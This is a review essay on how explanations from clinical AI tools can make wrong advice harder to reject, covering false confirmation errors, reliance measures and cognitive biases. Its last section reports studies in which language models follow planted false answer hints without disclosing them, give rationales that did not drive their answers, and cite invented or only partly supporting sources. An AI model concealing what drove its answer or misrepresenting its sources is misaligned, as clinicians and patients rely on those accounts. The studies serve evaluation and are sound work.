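# Why explanations can make wrong clinical AI advice harder to reject, and why trust does not measure safety

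## How a wrong answer can survive a clinician's review

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that offer clinicians a diagnosis, prediction or treatment recommendation for an individual patient. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) models that have learned patterns from large collections of past cases. The clinician still makes the decision. Because the model's calculations mean little to a doctor, developers increasingly show an explanation next to the advice, a combination researchers call explainable AI, or XAI. The explanation is meant to let clinicians notice when the advice is based on a bad reason.

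In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath. The doctor hears crackles low in the right lung and suspects pneumonia. The patient actually has heart failure, and the crackles come from fluid that has backed up into her lungs. The doctor enters the findings into a decision support tool, which outputs "pneumonia" and cites a shadow in the right lower lung on the X-ray, a cough and a raised white cell count. All three findings are correct, and the doctor had already noticed them. The doctor prescribes antibiotics and does not order the blood test or heart ultrasound that would have pointed to heart failure, so the patient waits another day for the right drugs.

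Rules for medical AI usually rely on the doctor to prevent this. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) collects several of these rules, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The doctor in the example had that power, but nothing on the screen gave her a reason to use it.

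### What a system can show as its reason

The tool in the example showed a list of factors, which are the findings that most affected the output, sometimes with a weight beside each. Software can compute such a list even when people can't interpret the model's inner workings. LIME, a well-known method, varies the inputs around a single case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes.

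A heat map does a similar job for images. It colours the regions of an X-ray or skin photograph that most influenced the output, which shows the reader where to look but not what is there. Colour over the lower right lung is as consistent with fluid as with infection. Other systems retrieve earlier patients with a known diagnosis whose images or records resemble the new patient's, and the reader has to judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. Language models can write a short rationale in the style of a colleague's note. They can also cite a guideline or an article, but a sound guideline on pneumonia is not evidence that a particular patient has pneumonia.

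An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to the reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Advice can be wrong even when its explanation is both. In the invented case, the shadow, the cough and the white cells may really have driven the output, which was still wrong. A faithful explanation helps by exposing bad reasons. If a heat map highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film instead of the lung, the doctor has grounds to reject the advice. If the explanation is plausible but has no real link to the model's calculation, she can't see the bad reason, and she can't tell from reading the explanation that it is unfaithful.

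*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on when to show people explanations, sums up earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, see a further difficulty with methods such as LIME, which produce a list of key features. The doctor has to turn that list into a reason, and her own assumptions about the case affect how she interprets it. For example, a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will tend to read a shadow as pneumonia.

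### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

A doctor's trust in a tool is an attitude, which studies usually measure with a questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is whether the doctor's decision follows the tool's advice. The two are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often participants went along with the AI.

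*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains how trust differs from reliance. Someone may trust a system highly because its output tends to match their own view, without having assessed the advice. Someone else may distrust a system but have to use it. For the patient, appropriate reliance matters more than trust. It means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and one of its sources is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance, which also harms patients. If the tool's output had been "heart failure" and the doctor had stuck to pneumonia, the woman would have received the same antibiotics and waited just as long.

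Even a direct count of how often doctors end up with the AI's answer doesn't show whether the advice changed their minds. The doctor in the example agreed with the tool, but she had held the same view before she opened it. To measure the effect of advice, a study needs to record doctors' answers before they see it.

### Eight outcomes, four of them errors

Once the clinician's first answer is recorded, three facts describe each case: whether that answer was right, whether the AI was right, and whether the clinician then changed answers. Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight possible outcomes. The table assumes a question with two possible answers, such as pneumonia or heart failure.

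| Clinician's first answer | AI advice | Clinician then | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays | Wrong | False confirmation error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Switches | Right | Correct false confirmation |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Wrong | False conflict error |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Right | Correct false conflict |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Wrong | True conflict error |
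| Wrong | Right | Switches | Right | Correct true conflict |
| Right | Right | Switches | Wrong | True confirmation error |
| Right | Right | Stays | Right | Correct true confirmation |

In these names, "true" or "false" refers to whether the AI's answer is correct, and "confirmation" or "conflict" refers to whether it matches the clinician's own answer. The case of the woman with heart failure was a false confirmation error because the AI's answer was wrong and matched the clinician's.

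Rikard Rosenbacke, Åsa Melhus and David Stuckler described three of the errors (false confirmation, false conflict and true conflict) in a 2024 letter to *Nature Communications*. They were commenting on an experiment in which clinicians used an explainable AI to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Three members of the team that ran the experiment, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), agreed in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* that these three errors mattered, and added the true confirmation error and the four correct outcomes. In a true confirmation error, the clinician makes the wrong final decision even though the clinician and the AI both had the right answer. Wies and colleagues suspect that an unrealistic explanation may cause this error by making good advice look bad.

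Wies and colleagues argue for counting successes as well as errors because an error rate needs both in its denominator. The letter had claimed that AI helped eliminate true conflict errors among the weakest clinicians. But when Wies and colleagues divided those errors by all the cases in which a weak clinician was wrong and the AI was right, the weakest group failed slightly more often than clinicians as a whole. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, by other researchers, has since applied all eight outcomes to oncologists who treat lung cancer.

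According to *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), researchers had long concentrated on true conflict errors, partly because they assumed too readily that the AI would be right. False confirmation is also hard to see. The doctor's answer is the same before and after the advice, so a study that looks only for changed answers will miss it. The AI does not cause the mistake, because the doctor has already made it, but the advice may remove the doubt that would have led her to look again.

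There is some evidence that advice matching a clinician's plan can make them more confident in it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians made treatment decisions with several kinds of AI information, and the most common form of agreement was confirmation of a plan they already had. One participant said that a prediction had made them more confident in trying fluids first. In many other cases, participants agreed with the information but denied that it had influenced them, and we can't tell from their remarks during the study whether they were right.

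"False confirmation" is also used more loosely for any wrong advice that a reassuring explanation makes acceptable. That would include a doctor who correctly suspected heart failure but switched to pneumonia on the tool's advice, which is a false conflict error. The strict sense, in which a wrong AI agrees with a wrong clinician, is worth keeping because the two errors need different remedies. In false conflict, the doctor needs help keeping her correct first answer. In false confirmation, she needs a reason to doubt her answer, and the AI's agreement doesn't give her one.

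When a question has only two answers, such as melanoma or mole, a doctor and a tool that are both wrong must agree, and a doctor who then changes her mind must be right. Most medical questions have more possible answers. If the tool's output had been a blood clot in the lung, the doctor and the tool would have disagreed and both been wrong, and the patient would have gained nothing whether the doctor switched or stayed. The table has no row for that case or for a compromise. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a patient with a small lung clot and a high risk of bleeding, for whom a system recommends full-dose blood thinners while the doctor prefers to watch and wait. The doctor might reasonably settle on a short course, which is neither switching nor staying.

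### Two measures of reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues, who study how people use AI advice, proposed two measures that come straight out of the table. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the clinician took the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the clinician kept the right answer:

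relative AI reliance = correct true conflicts ÷ (correct true conflicts + true conflict errors)

relative self-reliance = correct false conflicts ÷ (correct false conflicts + false conflict errors)

To see how the two measures behave, suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and her first answer is right for 70, while the AI is right for 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right for 56 patients, only the AI for 24, only the doctor for 14, and neither for 6. A doctor who always adopts the AI's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100 per cent, a relative self-reliance of zero, and 80 correct diagnoses. A doctor who never changes her answer has the reverse scores and 70 correct diagnoses. A doctor who chooses the right answer whenever only one of the two is right, and keeps her own when the AI agrees, scores 100 per cent on both measures and diagnoses 94 patients correctly.

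The other six are false confirmation errors, which neither measure includes. A study could therefore report perfect reliance on both measures even though some patients received the wrong diagnosis.

The doctor and the model may both be wrong for more than six patients, because doctors and models can find the same patients hard. If both are wrong for 12 patients, and each is as accurate overall as before, the most patients the doctor can get right by settling conflicts falls from 94 to 88. Wies and colleagues describe the correctness of clinician and AI as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without advice. This means the AI did not influence that diagnosis, but the two could still tend to be wrong about the same patients. In the paper's melanoma counts, doctor and AI were both wrong about one and a half times as often as would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

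Studies of explanations should report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, because a single figure for reliance would combine a gain in one with a loss in the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that contained examples with explanations that listed features, and with no explanation. Relative AI reliance was 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher with examples than with features alone, and relative self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. Examples therefore seem to have made participants more willing to accept correct advice but also more willing to abandon their own correct answers, although both ranges are wide and come close to zero.

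Most of the evidence on such measures comes from people who are not clinicians. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them tested novices.

### The dispute over AI as a second opinion

The worry about false confirmation grew out of an argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* over whether an AI could replace the second doctor whom hospitals sometimes ask to check a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel, two ethicists at RWTH Aachen University, start from what happens when doctors disagree. Each can give reasons, and discussing them either settles the matter or shows that more evidence is needed. A doctor who disagrees with an AI cannot question it in this way, but she is not free to simply ignore its output either.

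Kempt and Nagel's answer is the "rule of disagreement". If the AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, a second doctor must give an opinion. If it matches, they require no further step. They reason that without a disagreement the doctor has "no reason to assume they could be mistaken", whether or not the diagnosis is correct. Their concern is who can answer for a decision, and the rule has a clear advantage there because two humans are responsible for every contested diagnosis and the machine carries no responsibility. It also saves second doctors' time whenever the AI agrees with the first doctor.

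The rule works only if the doctor commits to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's output. In a 2021 post for the journal's blog, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, the same two authors predict that some doctors will look at the output first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. They propose designing systems that respond only after the doctor has given her diagnosis, and appealing to professional ethics.

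In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue that agreement between a doctor and an AI needs justification. The two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a doctor who cannot see why the AI matched her diagnosis does not know whether it has confirmed anything. If disagreement calls for a second human, they argue, then so does agreement. Later writers often cite this as a proposal to call a second doctor every time, but in the paper it works more as an objection. A second doctor in every case would wipe out the time that AI is supposed to save, which they give as a reason to reject the rule. They prefer more interpretable systems and better training for doctors.

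Both sides seem partly right in the invented example. If the doctor's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 62 of the 100 patients and are wrong about 6 of those, or roughly one in ten, while the doctor alone is wrong about three in ten. Agreement is therefore evidence that a diagnosis is right, as Kempt and Nagel assume. But if the doctor and AI share blind spots and are both wrong about 12 patients, the error rate among agreed diagnoses rises to about one in six, and under the rule of disagreement none of those 12 patients goes to a second doctor.

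Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* that the central question in the debate is how common false confirmation is and how much harm it does. They expect it to be pervasive, though they base that on simulations. They also say that the debate had not yet engaged with explainable AI. That is too strong, since Kempt and Nagel had discussed LIME and doubted that its output could count as reasoning, and Jongsma and Sand had pointed to interpretable systems as a way forward. Rosenbacke and colleagues' contribution was to bring explanations into an account of how errors survive. They advise doctors to decide before consulting the AI and to engage critically with its explanation, and they recommend that systems include prompts to make doctors aware of false confirmation. Critical engagement is hard when the explanation lists exactly what the doctor had already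 noticed. In his thesis, Rosenbacke adds that the amount of checking should depend on the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the tool.

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends that clinicians independently verify any clinically relevant output, but it still treats disagreement as the warning sign, calling it a diagnostic signal and linking it to a possible second opinion. Pozzi and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2022 objection, still list the belief that agreement is unproblematic among the field's mistaken assumptions. They also warn that explanations may backfire by giving a false sense of justification. However, they no longer look for a general rule. Because doctor and AI can both be right for different reasons, or both be wrong, they advise against any standard protocol for handling disagreements between the two.

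## Theory: when a reason is evidence and when it only persuades

An AI's explanation should make a doctor more confident in its advice only if such explanations look convincing more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If they look equally convincing in both cases, they can't help her tell right advice from wrong.

### How much a convincing explanation should count

Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, and its explanations convince a doctor of 90 per cent of the right diagnoses and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. She then believes 72 right diagnoses and 17 wrong ones, so about 81 per cent of the diagnoses she believes are right. She could have been 80 per cent sure of each diagnosis without reading the explanation. If the explanations convinced her of only 30 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, she would believe 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, and a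 convincing explanation should then make her about 92 per cent sure.

Both results follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

odds that the advice is right, after reading = odds before × (share of right answers that convince ÷ share of wrong answers that convince)

Before the doctor reads the explanation, the odds that the advice is right are 4 to 1. An explanation that convinces 90 per cent of the time when the advice is right and 85 per cent of the time when it is wrong multiplies those odds by about 1.06. With rates of 90 and 30 per cent, it multiplies them by 3. Only the ratio matters, so an explanation can become more convincing and less informative at the same time. If better writing raised the rates from 90 and 30 per cent to 99 and 90, the doctor would probably like the tool more, but a convincing explanation would again justify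 only about 81 per cent confidence in the advice.

An informative explanation helps mainly when it fails to convince the doctor, because that is when she acts differently. If explanations convince her of 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, she stays unconvinced by 8 right answers and 14 wrong ones. When she is unconvinced, her belief that the answer is right should therefore drop to about 36 per cent, which is a good reason to order another test. At rates of 90 and 85 per cent, it would drop only to 73 per cent. But she doesn't know the rates, and being convinced feels the same to her in either case.

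Even a doctor who weighed the informative explanation perfectly would follow 6 wrong answers, and a study that counts every wrong answer followed as overreliance would record all 6. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to grading reliance by outcome for this reason. It would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever party is more likely to be right, given what the person could know at the time. Outcomes still matter most to the patient, but one bad outcome doesn't show that the doctor reasoned badly.

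An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from most explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* for any explanation computed from the patient's data and the model's prediction. A reasoner who has both, and knows exactly how they relate to the disease, can already work out what the explanation contains. A real doctor can still benefit, because she has rarely used everything in the record and an explanation may draw her attention to something she missed. It can't do that if it lists only the cough, the shadow and the white cells she has already considered.

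Guo and colleagues measured this using hospital records and chest X-rays. The task was to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scored 0.5. Perfect use of the patient's data would have raised the average score by about 0.12, or a quarter, over knowing only how common the disease was. Four types of explanation, including LIME and similar past cases, carried much less information on their own than the patient's data did, and they added little to what the human decisions already reflected. The researchers produced those "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, so the result shows how much information the explanations contained, not how doctors use them.

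### What agreement is worth

Agreement between doctor and AI counts as evidence in the same way. In the earlier example, the doctor was right about 70 patients in 100 and the AI about 80. When they agreed, they were right about 90 per cent of the time if their errors were unrelated, and about 84 per cent if they tended to be wrong about the same patients. With unrelated errors, the AI matches 80 per cent of the doctor's right answers and 20 per cent of her wrong ones, so a match multiplies the odds that she is right by 4. With overlapping errors, it matches about 89 per cent of her right answers and 40 per cent of her wrong ones, so a match multiplies the odds by only 2.2.

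This happens whenever some patients are hard for both the doctor and the AI to diagnose, even if neither influences the other. The record may lack the decisive test, or the disease may resemble a more common one. The table shows 400 invented patients, a quarter of whom are hard to diagnose.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Doctor wrong | 90 | 30 | 120 |
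| AI wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Both right | 5 | 243 | 248 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 10% | 99% | 84% |

The AI is wrong in half of the hard cases and a tenth of the easy ones. Within each group, its error rate is the same whether or not the doctor is wrong. But three-quarters of the doctor's mistakes are in hard cases, so the AI is more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong.

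The 84 per cent figure is also an average over very different patients. When the doctor and the AI agree, they are almost always right on easy cases but wrong nine times in ten on hard ones. A doctor who senses that a case is unusual should therefore be much less reassured by the AI's agreement.

*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes the "wisdom of crowds" as the pooling of independent judgements from a large and diverse group. A doctor and a model that learned from other doctors' diagnoses are a small and not very diverse group, so their agreement is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. It is even weaker if the doctor typed her suspicion into a language model and the model repeated it.

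### Why a weak explanation can still persuade

People often don't weigh explanations in this way. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments and found that people who had to explain or imagine a possibility became more confident that it was true. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, describe a 1980 experiment in which people who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters came to believe more strongly that they do.

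Koehler argues that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information, and it makes the alternatives seem less plausible. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" above a list of findings does something similar when she works out how the findings fit that diagnosis.

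The people in those experiments produced the explanation themselves, whereas a doctor usually receives one. Tešić and Hahn ran five experiments on receiving explanations. An explanation made people more confident in a claim, partly by making its source seem more reliable. It made more difference when the source was unreliable to begin with. Trusting a person more because they explain a claim is sensible, since someone who can explain a claim usually knows more about it than someone who can't. But if software prints an explanation beside every output, right or wrong, a doctor can't judge from its presence alone whether the output is right.

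People also tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required real understanding and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after they wrote the explanations. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

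*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who receive explanations are particularly likely to overestimate what they have understood. One possible cause, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. A doctor who sees a highlighted shadow may feel she knows how the model diagnosed pneumonia, when she knows only which part of the image affected the output. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion could grow if people think a source knows more than it does, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

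Explaining raised people's confidence in a claim in the experiments Koehler reviewed, but in Rozenblit and Keil's it lowered their confidence in their own understanding. A doctor who asks herself why the patient might have pneumonia will probably become surer of pneumonia. If she had to explain step by step how the findings rule out heart failure, she would probably notice that they don't rule it out.

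It also matters whether the doctor sees the explanation before or after she forms her own diagnosis. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one meets. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation can become the anchor if people see it before they have formed a view. If the doctor decides first, her own diagnosis becomes the anchor, and she is less likely to abandon it whether it is right or wrong. She may then search the explanation for features that support her diagnosis, a form of confirmation bias. Fok and Weld expect lists of factors to encourage this when the factors match a person's intuition, and expect people to explain away any mismatch. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, warn that people also mistake being confirmed for being correct, but their paper is conceptual and its main case is a Google engineer's conversation with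 a chatbot.

Very little of this evidence comes from clinicians. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that experts as well as novices show the illusion of explanatory depth, so doctors probably do too, but this doesn't show that the illusion affects how they read AI explanations. The evidence from medicine is mostly about diagnosis without AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys that found a diagnostic error rate of around 10 to 15 per cent and attributed three-quarters of those errors to cognitive factors.

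### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right, so these biases don't make overreliance inevitable. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem alone, many people will defer to the AI. If the explanation makes checking much easier, they will check, and overreliance will fall.

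They tested this on 731 online workers, most of whom had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options while a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and this path ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although the estimate for medium mazes was in the direction of a benefit. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, where tracing the path took much less work than finding the exit alone.

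Other versions of the experiment varied how hard the AI's answer was to check or how much participants earned for correct answers. Participants overrelied on the AI more with written directions ("left, up, right") than with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze reduced overreliance compared with a bonus of 1 cent. Participants would give up more pay for a highlighted path than for written directions.

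This is good evidence that people use an explanation to catch errors when doing so is easy and worthwhile. But the researchers deliberately used perfect explanations, so every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. In the probability argument, this means an attentive reader would almost never find a wrong answer convincing. The researchers acknowledge that the task had low stakes and that their findings may not carry over to medicine. Clinical explanations often contain no visible flaw. The doctor treating the woman with heart failure could have checked all three findings in seconds and been no closer to the diagnosis, because checking the answer required a blood test or an ultrasound.

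Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, as does a sentence from a reliable source giving Einstein's birthplace. A list of factors usually doesn't, because it describes how the model reached its output and leaves the person to judge whether the output is true. An AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, and when it gives a bad reason for a right one, the doctor may reject correct advice or have to solve the case from scratch.

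For a single decision, they think verifiability matters more than faithfulness. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards with an argument that may still be sound. In medicine, an arrow pointing to a hairline fracture would be a verifiable explanation, because a radiologist can check for the crack regardless of how the arrow was produced. But if there is no crack under the arrow, there may still be one elsewhere in the bone.

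Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from published studies. On all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. On 21 of the other 24, including sepsis treatment, the only clinical task, the combination did not do better. On the remaining three, it did better with or without explanations. The pattern closely fits the theory but doesn't test it independently, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

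In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also want verification to take priority over explanation, but by verification they mean that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This testing doesn't depend on a doctor catching the error in an individual patient.

Guo and colleagues think the requirement that an explanation be verifiable is too strict. Information can help without proving anything, for example by showing that the model is unreliable, so the doctor relies more on what she has seen herself. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help people verify an answer. According to Fok and Weld,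 the AI was much more accurate than the people, so the highlights may have helped by making people follow it more often. Persuasion can improve average accuracy whenever the AI is better than the person, even though it also leads people to abandon some correct first answers.

People also lose the benefit of a good system when they ignore it. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. In a retrospective study, the tool recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and recognised them sooner. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. Amann and colleagues suspect that the lack of explanations and the many false alarms reduced the dispatchers'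 trust, but the trial did not test whether explanations would have helped. Amann and colleagues also caution that clinicians may read a correlation in an explanation as a cause, and that a transparent model can make errors harder to notice, possibly because users have too much information to process.

### Where the accounts differ

The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when clinicians see an explanation with the advice instead of the advice alone.

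| Situation | If explanations mainly persuade | If people weigh the cost of checking | If only verification helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, plausible explanation that is hard to check | More clinicians accept it | About as many accept it | No benefit, and perhaps more accept it |
| Wrong advice, explanation with an obvious flaw | Some accept it because there is a reason at all | Fewer accept it, especially in difficult cases | Fewer accept it |
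| Higher stakes | Little change | Fewer accept wrong advice | Little change unless they can verify the answer |

The two measures of reliance can help separate these accounts. Persuasion should raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, because clinicians adopt more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Explanations that make answers easy to verify should raise both measures. Overall accuracy alone can't distinguish the two effects if the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, because persuasion would then improve accuracy too.

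All three accounts give reason to worry about false confirmation. A doctor whose diagnosis matches the AI's sees little benefit in checking, even when checking is easy, and an explanation that repeats her own findings gives her nothing new to verify. The maze experiments don't show whether easy checking would help her, because they did not record participants' own answers before the advice appeared.

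## Tests of the AI alone: unfaithful reasons and agreement with the clinician's mistakes

Researchers don't need to recruit clinicians to measure how often AI models agree with a clinician's mistake or give a reason that did not affect their answer. This lets them test many models on thousands of answers. But these tests can't show how often a clinician would keep the wrong answer, because no clinician makes a decision in them.

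### Whether the stated reason affected the answer

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the finding it cites, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. If the tool in the example still outputs "pneumonia" without the white cell count, that answer did not depend on the count, even though the tool listed it as a reason.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a related check on heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced what image models had learned with random values, and some heat map methods still produced nearly the same picture.

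*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the removal test to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied the phrase from the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one phrase at a time. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points from initial levels of 86 to 92 per cent.

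In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six other models on 150 questions from the same collection. The models included GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI, and MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text. Each model named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one by one. On average, 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer, ranging from 13 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

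The paper's most surprising claim is that correct answers had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Deleting a cited concept changed 21 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then write a plausible reason. A simpler possibility is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, so a model can still answer correctly after one is deleted. MiniMax changed its answer after 3.5 per cent of deletions on easy questions and 38 per cent on hard ones. A low faithfulness score for a correct answer may therefore mean only that the question was easy.

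Random variation could also explain part of the difference. Bolla and colleagues do not describe asking the same question again with nothing deleted, but they ran a similar test in which GPT-4o mini reworded each question without changing its medical content. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. One of them, OpenBioLLM, changed its answer after 51 per cent of rewordings and 28 per cent of deletions. Some of the changes that counted as signs of a faithful explanation would therefore probably have happened without the deletion, especially if models' answers vary more on questions they get wrong. In the paper's worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, two of the three concepts that passed the deletion test were diagnoses the model had inferred. Neither appears in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the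 researchers deleted.

We can conclude little from the exact figure of 23.3 per cent, because overlapping clues make explanations look less faithful than they are and random changes make them look more faithful. But in both studies, models usually gave the same answer without the finding they had cited, so a doctor shouldn't assume that a cited finding decided the answer.

The cited concepts also varied from run to run. When Bolla and colleagues asked a model the same question ten times, any two of its lists shared only 3 to 14 per cent of their concepts on average, although most of its answers stayed the same. Some of this variation may be different wording for the same idea. The researchers warn against relying on agreement between models, because pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time but shared only 9 per cent of their cited concepts. The 9 per cent figure is weaker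 evidence than it looks, because a single model's lists overlapped about as little when it was asked the same question repeatedly.

Adding a false hint gives a clearer result than deleting a true one, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to their questions. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases but followed it about as often as the others. So a reader would usually have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

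All these questions were multiple choice, but a doctor is more likely to ask for a list of possible diagnoses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends extending the removal test to such lists. It also recommends testing faithfulness separately from correctness, because a model can give a complete and correct answer that its stated reasoning did not produce.

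### Citations that stop short of the claim

A citation looks easier to check than a list of factors because the doctor can open the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* divides the check into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action.

Models still sometimes fail the first of these. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 orthopaedic recommendations and checked the 2,736 references it supplied. It invented about 7 per cent of them, and only 49 per cent were correct in every detail. The most common mistake was a wrong PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main medical database.

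An AI may also cite a real source that has nothing to do with its claim. *Med-V1* (2026) reports a GPT-5 claim about emollients (skin moisturisers) with a reference number that led to an article on imaging in keyhole surgery. A doctor who opened the article would notice the mistake at once. A source on the right topic that supports only part of the claim is harder to catch, because the doctor has to compare the two point by point.

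*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement of this problem. Fourteen language models received relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They answered 222 invented clinical questions and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Another language model then judged whether the quotations fully supported each claim.

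Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 per cent. In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting date. Less often, models changed "should" to "must", or applied advice for people with diabetes to everyone.

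Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had received. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1 per cent. Many of its claims were therefore consistent with the guidelines, but a doctor could not have confirmed them from the quotations shown. Telling the models to support every point of every claim improved most of them but did not close the gap.

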